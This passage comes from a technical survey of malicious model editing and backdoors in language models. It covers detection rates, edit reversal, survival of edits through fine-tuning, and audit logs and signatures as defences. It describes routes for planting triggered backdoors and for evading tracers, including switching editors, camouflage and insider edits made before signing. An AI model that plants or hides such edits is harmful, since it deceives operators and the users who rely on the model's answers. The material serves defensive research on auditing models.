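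An output counts as "restored" if its first token matches the original model's. After one reversal, Llama 3 8B completed "Tim Tebow plays" with "for the New York Jets", which counts as restored even though the original had "for the New York Mets". Reversal also brought the models much closer to the originals on a fuller measure, the average KL divergence on the edited prompts, which fell from 10.1 to 0.6 on Llama 3 8B and from 9.0 to 1.5 on Qwen2.5-7B. Reversed versions of Llama 3 8B did as well as the edited versions on six standard language tests.

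The same operation gives a rough test for whether a matrix contains an edit. Youssef and colleagues dropped between zero and 15 parts and counted how many different continuations the model produced for each of 100 Wikipedia passages. Edited versions of GPT-J averaged 2.46 continuations, compared with 1.37 for the unedited model. The gap was smaller on Llama 3 8B, at 1.84 compared with 1.36. These are averages without a detection rate, so they don't show how often a defender would be right about a single suspect model.

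### Screening models nobody suspects

Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, measured detection rates directly. They changed fewer than ten neurons in each of three open models so that an AI agent using the model would issue the attacker's chosen command when a trigger appeared. Without the trigger, the command never appeared, and the mean KL divergence from the original model was between 0.002 and 0.018 on the two models for which the main results report it. Ordinary testing would therefore have had little chance of finding these backdoors.

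Their detector needs no reference model. It takes five measurements of individual neurons, such as whether a neuron's weights are unusually large or small for its layer, and combines them into one probability. They trained it on 151 models and tested it on 66. It flagged 32 of the 35 edited models (91.4%) and 3 of the 31 clean ones (9.7%).

Zeng and colleagues also gave two AI systems the files of one model at a time, with up to two hours to inspect its weights and run it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of 114 edited models and one of 103 clean ones, and gave no verdict on the rest. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 cleared 96 of the 103 clean models, but it also cleared 47 of the 114 edited ones.

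A high detection rate doesn't make a flag trustworthy if edited models are rare. Suppose that one model in 1,000 on a hosting site is edited. The probability that a flagged model is edited is then

$$\frac{0.914 \times 0.001}{0.914 \times 0.001 + 0.097 \times 0.999} \approx 0.009$$

Out of 100,000 models, the detector would flag 91 of the 100 edited ones and about 9,700 clean ones, so roughly 1% of its flags would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for the AI auditors and for a defender who already has reason to think one model in ten is edited.

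| Detector | Edited models flagged | Clean models flagged | Flags that are right, 1 in 1,000 edited | Flags that are right, 1 in 10 edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five measurements | 91.4% | 9.7% | 0.9% | 51% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.8% | 1.0% | 7% | 89% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 1.9% | 3% | 76% |

The detector could still be useful as a first filter. If one model in 1,000 were edited, the detector would clear about 90% of the models, and only about one in 10,500 of those would be edited. A hosting site could then reserve more demanding checks for the rest, such as comparing each flagged model with its stated original. Zeng and colleagues recommend that comparison because fine-tuning and compression change weights throughout the model, while their edits make large changes to a few neurons.

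The detector raised three false alarms among 31 clean models, so its true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 26%. If one model in 1,000 were edited, that rate would have to be below 0.1% for half the flags to be right, and showing this would take about 3,000 clean models without a false alarm. The edited test models were also variants of the three base models that the detector had trained on, and every edit used the same method, so the 91.4% measures how well the detector recognises that method on variants of those models.

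### Reading a fine-tuned update

*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) studied backdoors created by ordinary fine-tuning on poisoned examples rather than model editing. The fine-tuning changed every layer of Gemma 3 270M, a very small open model from Google. When a trigger phrase appeared, the model wrote code that sent its web requests to the wrong address.

A script compared the weights before and after fine-tuning and made a one-page list of the tokens the change affected most. GPT-6 Astra then read the list together with a short description of what the update was meant to do. It flagged 40 of 47 backdoored models and correctly described the planted change in all 40. It also flagged 7 of 320 clean models, a false-alarm rate of 2.2%. At these rates, if one model in 1,000 were backdoored, only about 4% of the flagged models would be backdoored.

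The description of an update's purpose helps separate malicious changes from legitimate ones. When the description said that the new address was intended, GPT-6 Astra flagged only one of the 47. An operator could check edits in the same way, by looking for anything an update changes besides the one chancellor it was meant to change. Much of this success is due to the script, though, and Bulut couldn't show that the AI reader did better than a simple rule applied to the same page.

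The method did badly outside the case it was designed for. It missed all 12 backdoors that changed one character of an address, and found 2 of 16 harmful backdoors of types that another AI system had proposed. It also found none of 48 backdoors in LoRA adapters, which are small sets of added weights. Half of the page is based on a part of the model that these adapters don't change, so that half was blank.

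Comparing outputs worked better. Bulut ran the original and updated models on six ordinary tasks without the trigger and listed the tokens that the update had made at least twice as likely. Given that list, GPT-6 Astra flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored models and 41 of the 48 adapters. The improvement on the adapters was too large to be chance, though the improvement of six on the 47 models could be.

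This success probably depended on poor locality. When the trigger was absent, the backdoored models nearly always wrote the right address, but the wrong one had become more likely, and the comparison detected that change. A backdoor that didn't change those probabilities would be much harder to detect this way. The edits in *Lazare, veni foras* may be closer to such a backdoor, since they hardly changed the probabilities on ordinary inputs.

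### Whether better locality shrinks the trace

There are reasons to expect a larger trace. Protecting old knowledge can require a longer update, as in the two-dimensional example. There is also a minimum size. To move the value for a key $k$ by $r$, a change to the matrix must satisfy

$$\|\Delta\| \ge \frac{\|r\|}{\|k\|}$$

and locality constraints can only push it above that. But a reader without the original matrix needs the edit to stand out from everything else stored there, and total size is a poor guide to that. Youssef and colleagues tested several editors one edit at a time:

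| Editor | Model | New answer named | Parts dropped for best reversal | Original answer restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEND | GPT2-XL | 99.5% | 1 | 74% |
| ROME | GPT2-XL | 99.4% | 11 | 94% |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 1.9% | 475 | 81% |
| ROME | Llama 3 8B | 96.5% | 15 | 80% |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 2.8% | 2,162 | 64% |
| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 91.2% | 33 | 55% |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 66.2% | 54 | 75% |

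The tracer failed almost completely on AlphaEdit edits, even though it had been trained on examples of them. Reversing AlphaEdit edits to Llama 3 8B meant discarding more than half of the 4,096 parts of each edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues report tests of general abilities only for reversals of ROME edits, so it is unclear how well a model works after this much has been removed.

They think that projecting the update away from preserved knowledge makes the edit less pronounced. This fits how the method works, since the largest parts of a matrix probably serve heavily used keys, and the projection avoids those. They also suggest that AlphaEdit overfits less to the new answer. This second explanation is harder to accept for GPT2-XL, where Gupta and colleagues found AlphaEdit's answers as overconfident as EMMET's.

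AlphaEdit also differs from ROME by spreading each edit over five matrices, which leaves a weaker trace in each. This can't be the whole explanation, because MEMIT also spreads its edits and the tracer still identified 91% of its answers on Qwen2.5-7B. But the tests of MEMIT and AlphaEdit used different models, so they don't isolate the effect of the projection. A cleaner experiment would vary the strength of the protection in one editor on one model and measure the trace each time.

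AlphaEdit hides almost nothing from a defender who can subtract the original weights from the edited ones. Sun and colleagues recovered 95% to 99% of the subjects this way after 100 AlphaEdit edits, at least as many as for MEMIT, even though the tracer is nearly useless against AlphaEdit. Better locality therefore seems to help an attacker mainly against people who don't have the original model.

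### An attacker who knows the detector

Researchers have mostly tested these detectors on edits that weren't designed to evade them. Bulut says the results don't cover an attacker who knows the method. Zeng and colleagues tested their detector on one family of edits and call for tests on others, so its performance on ROME or AlphaEdit edits is unknown. The camouflage is the main exception, because Sun and colleagues designed it to defeat their own method and measured how well it worked.

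An attacker can defeat the tracer by using AlphaEdit instead of ROME, and both methods are public. An attacker could also try to make an edit's weights look statistically ordinary, or hide the edit in a legitimate round of fine-tuning. Making the weights look ordinary might make the edit less reliable or less local, and the edit would still have to meet the minimum size above. No one has tested how much reliability or locality would be lost, or whether the detectors would still work.

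None of these tricks helps a redistributor who claims to offer an exact copy, because any difference from the developer's files proves that somebody changed them. The redistributor can avoid that test by claiming to have improved the model, which could innocently explain any difference. A downloader would then have to judge the change itself, with tools that have so far worked best on pure edits or on one type of backdoor.

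Zeng and colleagues recommend cryptographic signatures, which show who approved the weights and whether anyone has changed them since. Insiders are harder to catch this way, because if an employee edits the model before the company signs it, the signature will match and the edited weights will become the reference copy.

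## Whether a long history of edits hides a malicious one

If an operator has corrected a model 10,000 times, about 10,000 of its answers have been edited, nearly all of them deliberately. A detector that labels an answer "edited" will usually be correct, but the label will almost never help the operator, who needs to know whether any edit is harmful or was added without anyone requesting it. Most detection experiments test a much easier case, a single edit in a clean model.

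### One edit among thousands

The update formula suggests how much harder it becomes to find a malicious edit among many, though this is only a calculation. Each edit adds a rank-one matrix to the matrix it changes. In Llama 3 8B, the edited matrices are 4,096 by 14,336, so the rank of the total change can't exceed 4,096. After about 4,096 independent edits, the total change reaches that limit, and its rank can no longer be used to count the edits.

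Individual edits blur together well before that. Suppose one edit raises the first output by 1 for the key $(1, 0)$, and another raises the second output by 1 for the key $(0, 1)$. With $u = (0.71, 0.71)$ and $w = (0.71, -0.71)$, the total change is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0\\ 0 & 0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix} = uu^\top + ww^\top$$

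Singular value decomposition can return either pair of parts, because all four have the same strength. In the pair on the right, each part is an equal mixture of the two edits. With 10,000 edits of similar strength, a malicious one contributes about 0.01% of the squared size of the change, and it need not correspond to any single part. Someone with only the current weights would have little chance of identifying it.

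A defender who also has the original weights can still look for subjects. For MEMIT, multiplying the total change by the protected-key matrix $C$ gives

$$\Delta C = \sum_{i=1}^{N} r_i'\,k_i^\top$$

where $k_i$ is the key of edited subject $i$ and $r_i'$ is a vector the defender doesn't need to know. In the first edited layer, a subject's key stays the same throughout the history, because nothing before that matrix changes. Each row is therefore a mixture of the edited subjects' keys, however many batches the operator used.

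The table gives a subject's estimated score, which is the share of its key's length that lies in the space spanned by those rows. The estimates assume that edited keys are perpendicular to one another and that everything else points in random directions.

| Edits | Score of an edited subject | Score of an unedited subject |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.08 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| 4,096 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
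| 10,000 | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| 14,336 | 0.53 | 0.53 |

The gap narrows after 4,096 edits and closes at 14,336, when the edited keys fill the whole space. Real keys share directions, so the gap would probably close sooner in practice. By this estimate, 1,000 edits hide very little from someone with the original weights, and a million hide almost everything from this particular test.

### Tests with many edits

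Sun and colleagues tested the lower end of that range. They applied up to ten batches of 100 edits with MEMIT or AlphaEdit, then tried to recover the edited subjects from the total weight difference alone. After 1,000 edits, they recovered 95% to 99% of the subjects on CounterFact and nearly all of them on ZsRE, across three models.

These recovery rates are less impressive than the same rates for 100 edits. If the candidate list held its usual 2,000 names, half were edited, and guessing would have recovered 50% of the edited names. Sun and colleagues also acknowledge that their assumption that edits are independent weakens as the number of edits approaches the smaller dimension of the matrix.

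The results are more useful to an auditor who has a list of the legitimate edits. Suppose the operator logged 999 edits and someone made one more without logging it. At a recovery rate of 95%, the method would return 1,000 names, of which about 50 would be wrong. After crossing off the logged names, the auditor would have about 51 left to investigate, with a 95% chance that the unlogged subject is among them. At 98%, the rate for MEMIT on Llama 3 8B, about 21 would remain.

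Youssef and colleagues tested whether dropping the largest parts of each edited matrix could reverse many edits without the original weights. The table shows the percentage of original answers this restored, with the number of parts dropped in brackets. A dash marks a combination they didn't report.

| Editor | Model | One edit | 1,000 edits in one batch | 1,000 edits in ten batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
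| MEMIT | Qwen2.5-7B | 55 (33) | 47 (1,065) | 49 (565) |
| MEMIT | Mistral 7B | 75 (54) | 67 (490) | – |
| MEMIT | GPT-J | – | 59 (105) | 59 (125) |
| MEMIT | GPT2-XL | – | – | 81 (750) |
| AlphaEdit | GPT2-XL | 81 (475) | 81 (550) | 81 (465) |
| AlphaEdit | Llama 3 8B | 64 (2,162) | 63 (1,065) | 62 (1,165) |

Youssef and colleagues regard this as evidence that the method is robust, and the success rates held up fairly well. But MEMIT edits became much more spread out. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best result required dropping 33 parts for a single edit and 1,065 for a batch of 1,000 edits. AlphaEdit's edits were already spread out, so a longer history made little difference to them.

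Reversal also can't separate good edits from bad ones. An operator who used it to remove one planted falsehood would lose most of the other 999 corrections as well. Youssef and colleagues didn't test their tracing method on models with many edits, and it is poorly suited to them because it produces one answer for each matrix. After 1,000 edits there would be 1,000 correct answers, and there would be no particular reason to expect the malicious one first.

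### Whether later edits remove it

Lifelong editors aim to stop later edits from overwriting earlier ones, and they protect malicious edits along with the rest. Without this protection, a planted falsehood might disappear as later edits overwrite it. After Liu and colleagues made 10,000 edits, 92.5% of them still worked, so a falsehood among the 10,000 would probably have survived too.

Even a deliberate correction may not remove it completely. Suppose that a malicious edit asks for an output to rise by 1, and that a later correction with the same key asks for no rise. An editor that applies MEMIT repeatedly measures the required change from the current model, so the correction mostly wins. The batch-equivalent formula treats both requests as equally valid and minimises

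$$(x-1)^2 + (x-0)^2$$

which gives a rise of $x = 0.5$ if the protected keys have little influence. The falsehood is weakened but still affects the model. To remove it properly, the operator would have to delete the original request and recompute the total change, which requires knowing that the request exists.

### Whether fine-tuning removes it

Companies often fine-tune a model after downloading it. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects edits across 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and training method. They fine-tuned the models on unrelated questions, mostly tests of common sense. The table shows edit success on ZsRE, in per cent, after 1,000 edits. Full fine-tuning, unlike LoRA, changes all of the model's original weights.

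| Model | Editor | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

Fine-tuning usually weakens edits, but the amount is hard to predict. Full fine-tuning left nearly every edit working in GPT-J but removed most of them from Llama 2. A defender therefore can't be sure that fine-tuning will remove a malicious edit, and an attacker can make it more likely that at least one survives by planting several falsehoods. If each of five falsehoods has an independent 50% chance of surviving, at least one will survive 97% of the time.

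AlphaEdit's edits tended to be more fragile than MEMIT's. Cheng and colleagues suggest this is because AlphaEdit writes into directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. Fine-tuning can change those directions freely because they barely affect the answers it is training. If they are right, the projection that protects unrelated answers and makes an edit harder to trace also makes the edit easier to erase by accident.

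The reported counts of individual edits are less reliable. Fine-tuning GPT-J with DoRA, a variant of LoRA, after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits lowered edit success from 89.8% to 23.6%. Yet the reported share of successful edits that failed after fine-tuning is zero, which is hard to reconcile with such a large drop.

Erasing an edit doesn't necessarily restore the correct answer. In one example, the original model said that the engraver Laurent Cars worked in Paris, and an edit changed this to Philadelphia. After fine-tuning, the model said London. An investigator would see a wrong answer with no obvious connection to the edit. In Cheng and colleagues' examples, the edits that survived fine-tuning tended to have common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", while an edit with a rare answer, such as "Lecanorales" (an order of fungi), disappeared.

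Fine-tuning can also make a failed edit work. One edit was supposed to change the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues think that conflicting edits had suppressed the new answer and that fine-tuning removed the conflict. If so, a long history of edits could hide a malicious one from someone who tests the model before fine-tuning, and the falsehood could appear afterwards.

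A defender could fine-tune only the edited layers. Cheng and colleagues tested this separately, after making 1,000 AlphaEdit edits to Llama 2 using CounterFact. Fine-tuning all layers lowered edit success from 100% to 90.6%, while fine-tuning only the edited layers lowered it to 57.8%. The narrower training also left the model worse at the new tasks, with an average score of 65.4 compared with 81.0. Its advantage in removing edits may depend on the set-up, because edit success after fine-tuning was only 49% to 57% in their main experiments, which used the same model, editor, benchmark and number of edits. This treatment would also remove good edits along with bad ones.

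Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, examined single edits, which are closer to planting one falsehood. They edited 50 facts in GPT2-XL and compared them with 100 facts the model had learned in training. About 80% of the learned facts survived editing, and fine-tuning hardly changed that figure. Edited facts were generally more likely to disappear, but this depended on the fine-tuning data. ROME's edits lasted best when the fine-tuning text had the same format as the edits.

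Wen and Zhang also found that edits lasted longer when they froze the layers containing them. When they trained only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts survived as well as learned ones. Cheng and colleagues found the opposite in Llama 2, where edit success fell to 60.3% when they trained only the non-edited layers. One possible reason is that training the layers before an edit changes the keys that reach it, while training only later layers does not. A company that fine-tunes only the last few layers to save money could therefore preserve a malicious edit.

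Backdoors seem more durable than false facts. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that backdoors made with the editing method BadEdit kept working after fine-tuning in models from GPT2-XL to Llama 2 13B. The experiments mainly covered classification, factual answers and the tone of dialogue, so it is unclear whether backdoors that trigger more complicated behaviour would also survive.

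*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a similar result for 17 models whose backdoors came from fine-tuning rather than editing. After another round of fine-tuning, this time on clean data, the backdoors still worked 99% of the time. This isn't very surprising, because clean data doesn't contain the trigger, so nothing in the training penalizes the model's response to it.

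A repair that used a clean reference model to identify the suspicious direction in the weights worked much better. It lowered the backdoors' average success rate to 14%, and 14 of the 17 models stayed within the researchers' limits on remaining backdoor success and lost performance. Removing three directions instead of one reduced the number of models within those limits to six. After thousands of legitimate edits, a model would also differ from the clean one in many harmless ways, so the right direction would presumably be harder to identify.

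### What records can settle

With good records, an operator doesn't have to search the final weights for one edit. The simplest record is a cryptographic signature on the original model. The developer computes a short fingerprint of the files and signs it with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Changing even one weight changes the fingerprint.

In lifelong editing the weights are supposed to change, so the original signature stops matching after the first correction. The operator then needs a log that connects the signed model to the one in use. Each entry should contain the request, who submitted it, what source supported it and who approved it. The log should also record the editor's settings and the order of the edits, because most sequential editors produce different weights if the order changes. For UltraEdit, the log would also need to include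 the running averages.

An auditor can then replay the log by applying every recorded edit to the signed original, and compare the result with the deployed weights. At the speeds Ma and colleagues measured on Llama 3 8B, replaying 10,000 edits would take about 12 minutes with UltraEdit and 17 hours with AlphaEdit. This is an advantage over fine-tuning, where the equivalent check means repeating the training.

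The two sets of weights may not match exactly, because computers round numbers and different processors add them in different orders. Small errors can also change the outcome of the search for a target value, so the log should store the target values themselves. What remains then should be mostly rounding error, and an edit looks quite different from that. If independent errors of typical size $\epsilon$ affect every entry of a 4,096 by 14,336 matrix, their total size and their largest single part are about

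$$\epsilon\sqrt{4{,}096 \times 14{,}336} \approx 7{,}660\,\epsilon \qquad\text{and}\qquad \epsilon\left(\sqrt{4{,}096}+\sqrt{14{,}336}\right) \approx 184\,\epsilon$$

An unlogged edit falls entirely in one part, so it could stand out even if it were up to about 40 times smaller than the total rounding error. Real rounding errors aren't fully independent, which would reduce that margin.

Replaying the legitimate edits also lets an auditor subtract them from the deployed model. If someone made one extra edit with a batch-equivalent editor, the difference between the replayed and deployed weights would be a rank-one matrix, regardless of when they made the edit. The auditor could then apply Sun and colleagues' method to that difference to look for the edit's subject, as if the extra edit were the only one made to a clean model.

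An auditor who has the original weights and the log can check for unlogged edits with less computation than replaying every edit would take. They can compute the keys of the logged subjects and remove those directions from $\Delta C$. Almost nothing should remain unless an edit is missing from the log, in which case the part of its key that doesn't overlap with the logged keys remains. For random keys, this part would be 93% of the key's squared length after 1,000 logged edits and 30% after 10,000. These percentages are estimates from the formula and would need to be tested on real keys.

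Another option is to store each change to the weights. A single edit to one matrix takes 4,096 numbers for the output direction and 14,336 for the input direction, compared with about 59 million for the whole matrix. 10,000 such edits would take roughly as much space as three full copies of the edited layers. The auditor could then examine each change separately, however long the history is.

Such records are much less useful for a downloaded model if nobody requires them. Youssef and colleagues point out that to check a claimed improvement, a hosting site would have to establish that particular data, training steps and settings produced it. Zeng and colleagues recommend that hosting sites show users where each model came from and whether anyone has audited it before they can download it. They also want sites to state that passing an audit doesn't guarantee safety. A site that required a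 signed original and an edit log could run the replay itself, at least for models that differ from the original only through editing.

### Harmful edits that somebody approved

All of these checks detect mismatches between the log and the weights, so they miss a harmful request that went through the normal process. The request is in the log, and replaying the log produces exactly the deployed model.

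A false edit could enter the history if an operator's software builds edits automatically from outside sources. Someone might change a web page just long enough for the software to read that Olaf Scholz is chancellor again. Attack experiments such as those by Chen, Huang and Mao and their colleagues gave the attacker direct use of the editor, so their success rates measure what a false edit does once it is made, not how many false requests an operator's checks would let through.

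A log makes the content of such an edit easier to check, because the reviewer can read "chancellor of Germany: Merz to Scholz" and compare it with another source instead of guessing which of the model's facts to test. But at one minute per request, checking 10,000 requests would take about 167 hours. A random 5% sample would take about eight hours to check but have only a 5% chance of including a particular malicious request. Classifiers that sort edits by type would help only a little, since even Li's best one mislabelled about 14% of answers.

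It makes more sense to concentrate on edit requests that could do the most harm or that come from a single unfamiliar source. For these, an operator could require two independent sources and approval by someone other than the submitter, which would also prevent insiders from approving their own edits.

The log is much more useful once someone notices a false answer, because the operator can then find the request behind it and examine everything else from the same person or source. They can remove the bad entries and replay the rest, which keeps the legitimate corrections that Youssef and colleagues' reversal would discard.

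The log needs protection because an insider who can change both the weights and the log could add a false entry under a colleague's name. If each new entry includes the previous entry's fingerprint, later changes to existing entries can be detected, provided that someone outside the insider's control keeps a copy of the latest fingerprint. This doesn't stop the insider from adding a false entry in the first place.

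### Auditing edits that are meant to stay private

Sun and colleagues suggest that policymakers and hosting sites consider making "edit auditability" a standard requirement. Regulators and outside auditors could then use subject recovery to check a developer's claims about an update.

Recovering the edited subjects isn't enough to establish what an update does. If the developer declares an edit about Germany's chancellor, finding "Germany" in the weights doesn't show whether the new answer is Merz or Scholz, so the auditor still has to query the model.

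Auditability conflicts with privacy when an operator edits a model to remove private phone numbers. Anyone could use a public log of the edits to learn whose numbers to look for in the old version. Keeping the log secret doesn't protect those people if both versions are public, because subject recovery can still reveal their names.

Sun and colleagues' camouflage would help hide the names, but it also obstructs an honest audit. With 100 MEMIT edits to Llama 3 8B, an auditor could recover 66% of the edited subjects from the model's outputs without camouflage and 3% with fairly strong camouflage. The model's accuracy on facts about the unrelated subjects used as cover fell from 51% to 36%, so protecting one person's privacy could make the model less accurate about someone else. Sun and colleagues haven't tested the camouflage over a long series of updates and warn that the damage may accumulate.

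A partial compromise is to give the full log to a trusted auditor and publish only the log's fingerprint. The auditor can replay the edits, and the public can check later that nobody has rewritten the log. This works best for a company that keeps its weights private. If the weights are public, the operator has to decide whether outsiders should be able to identify the edits.
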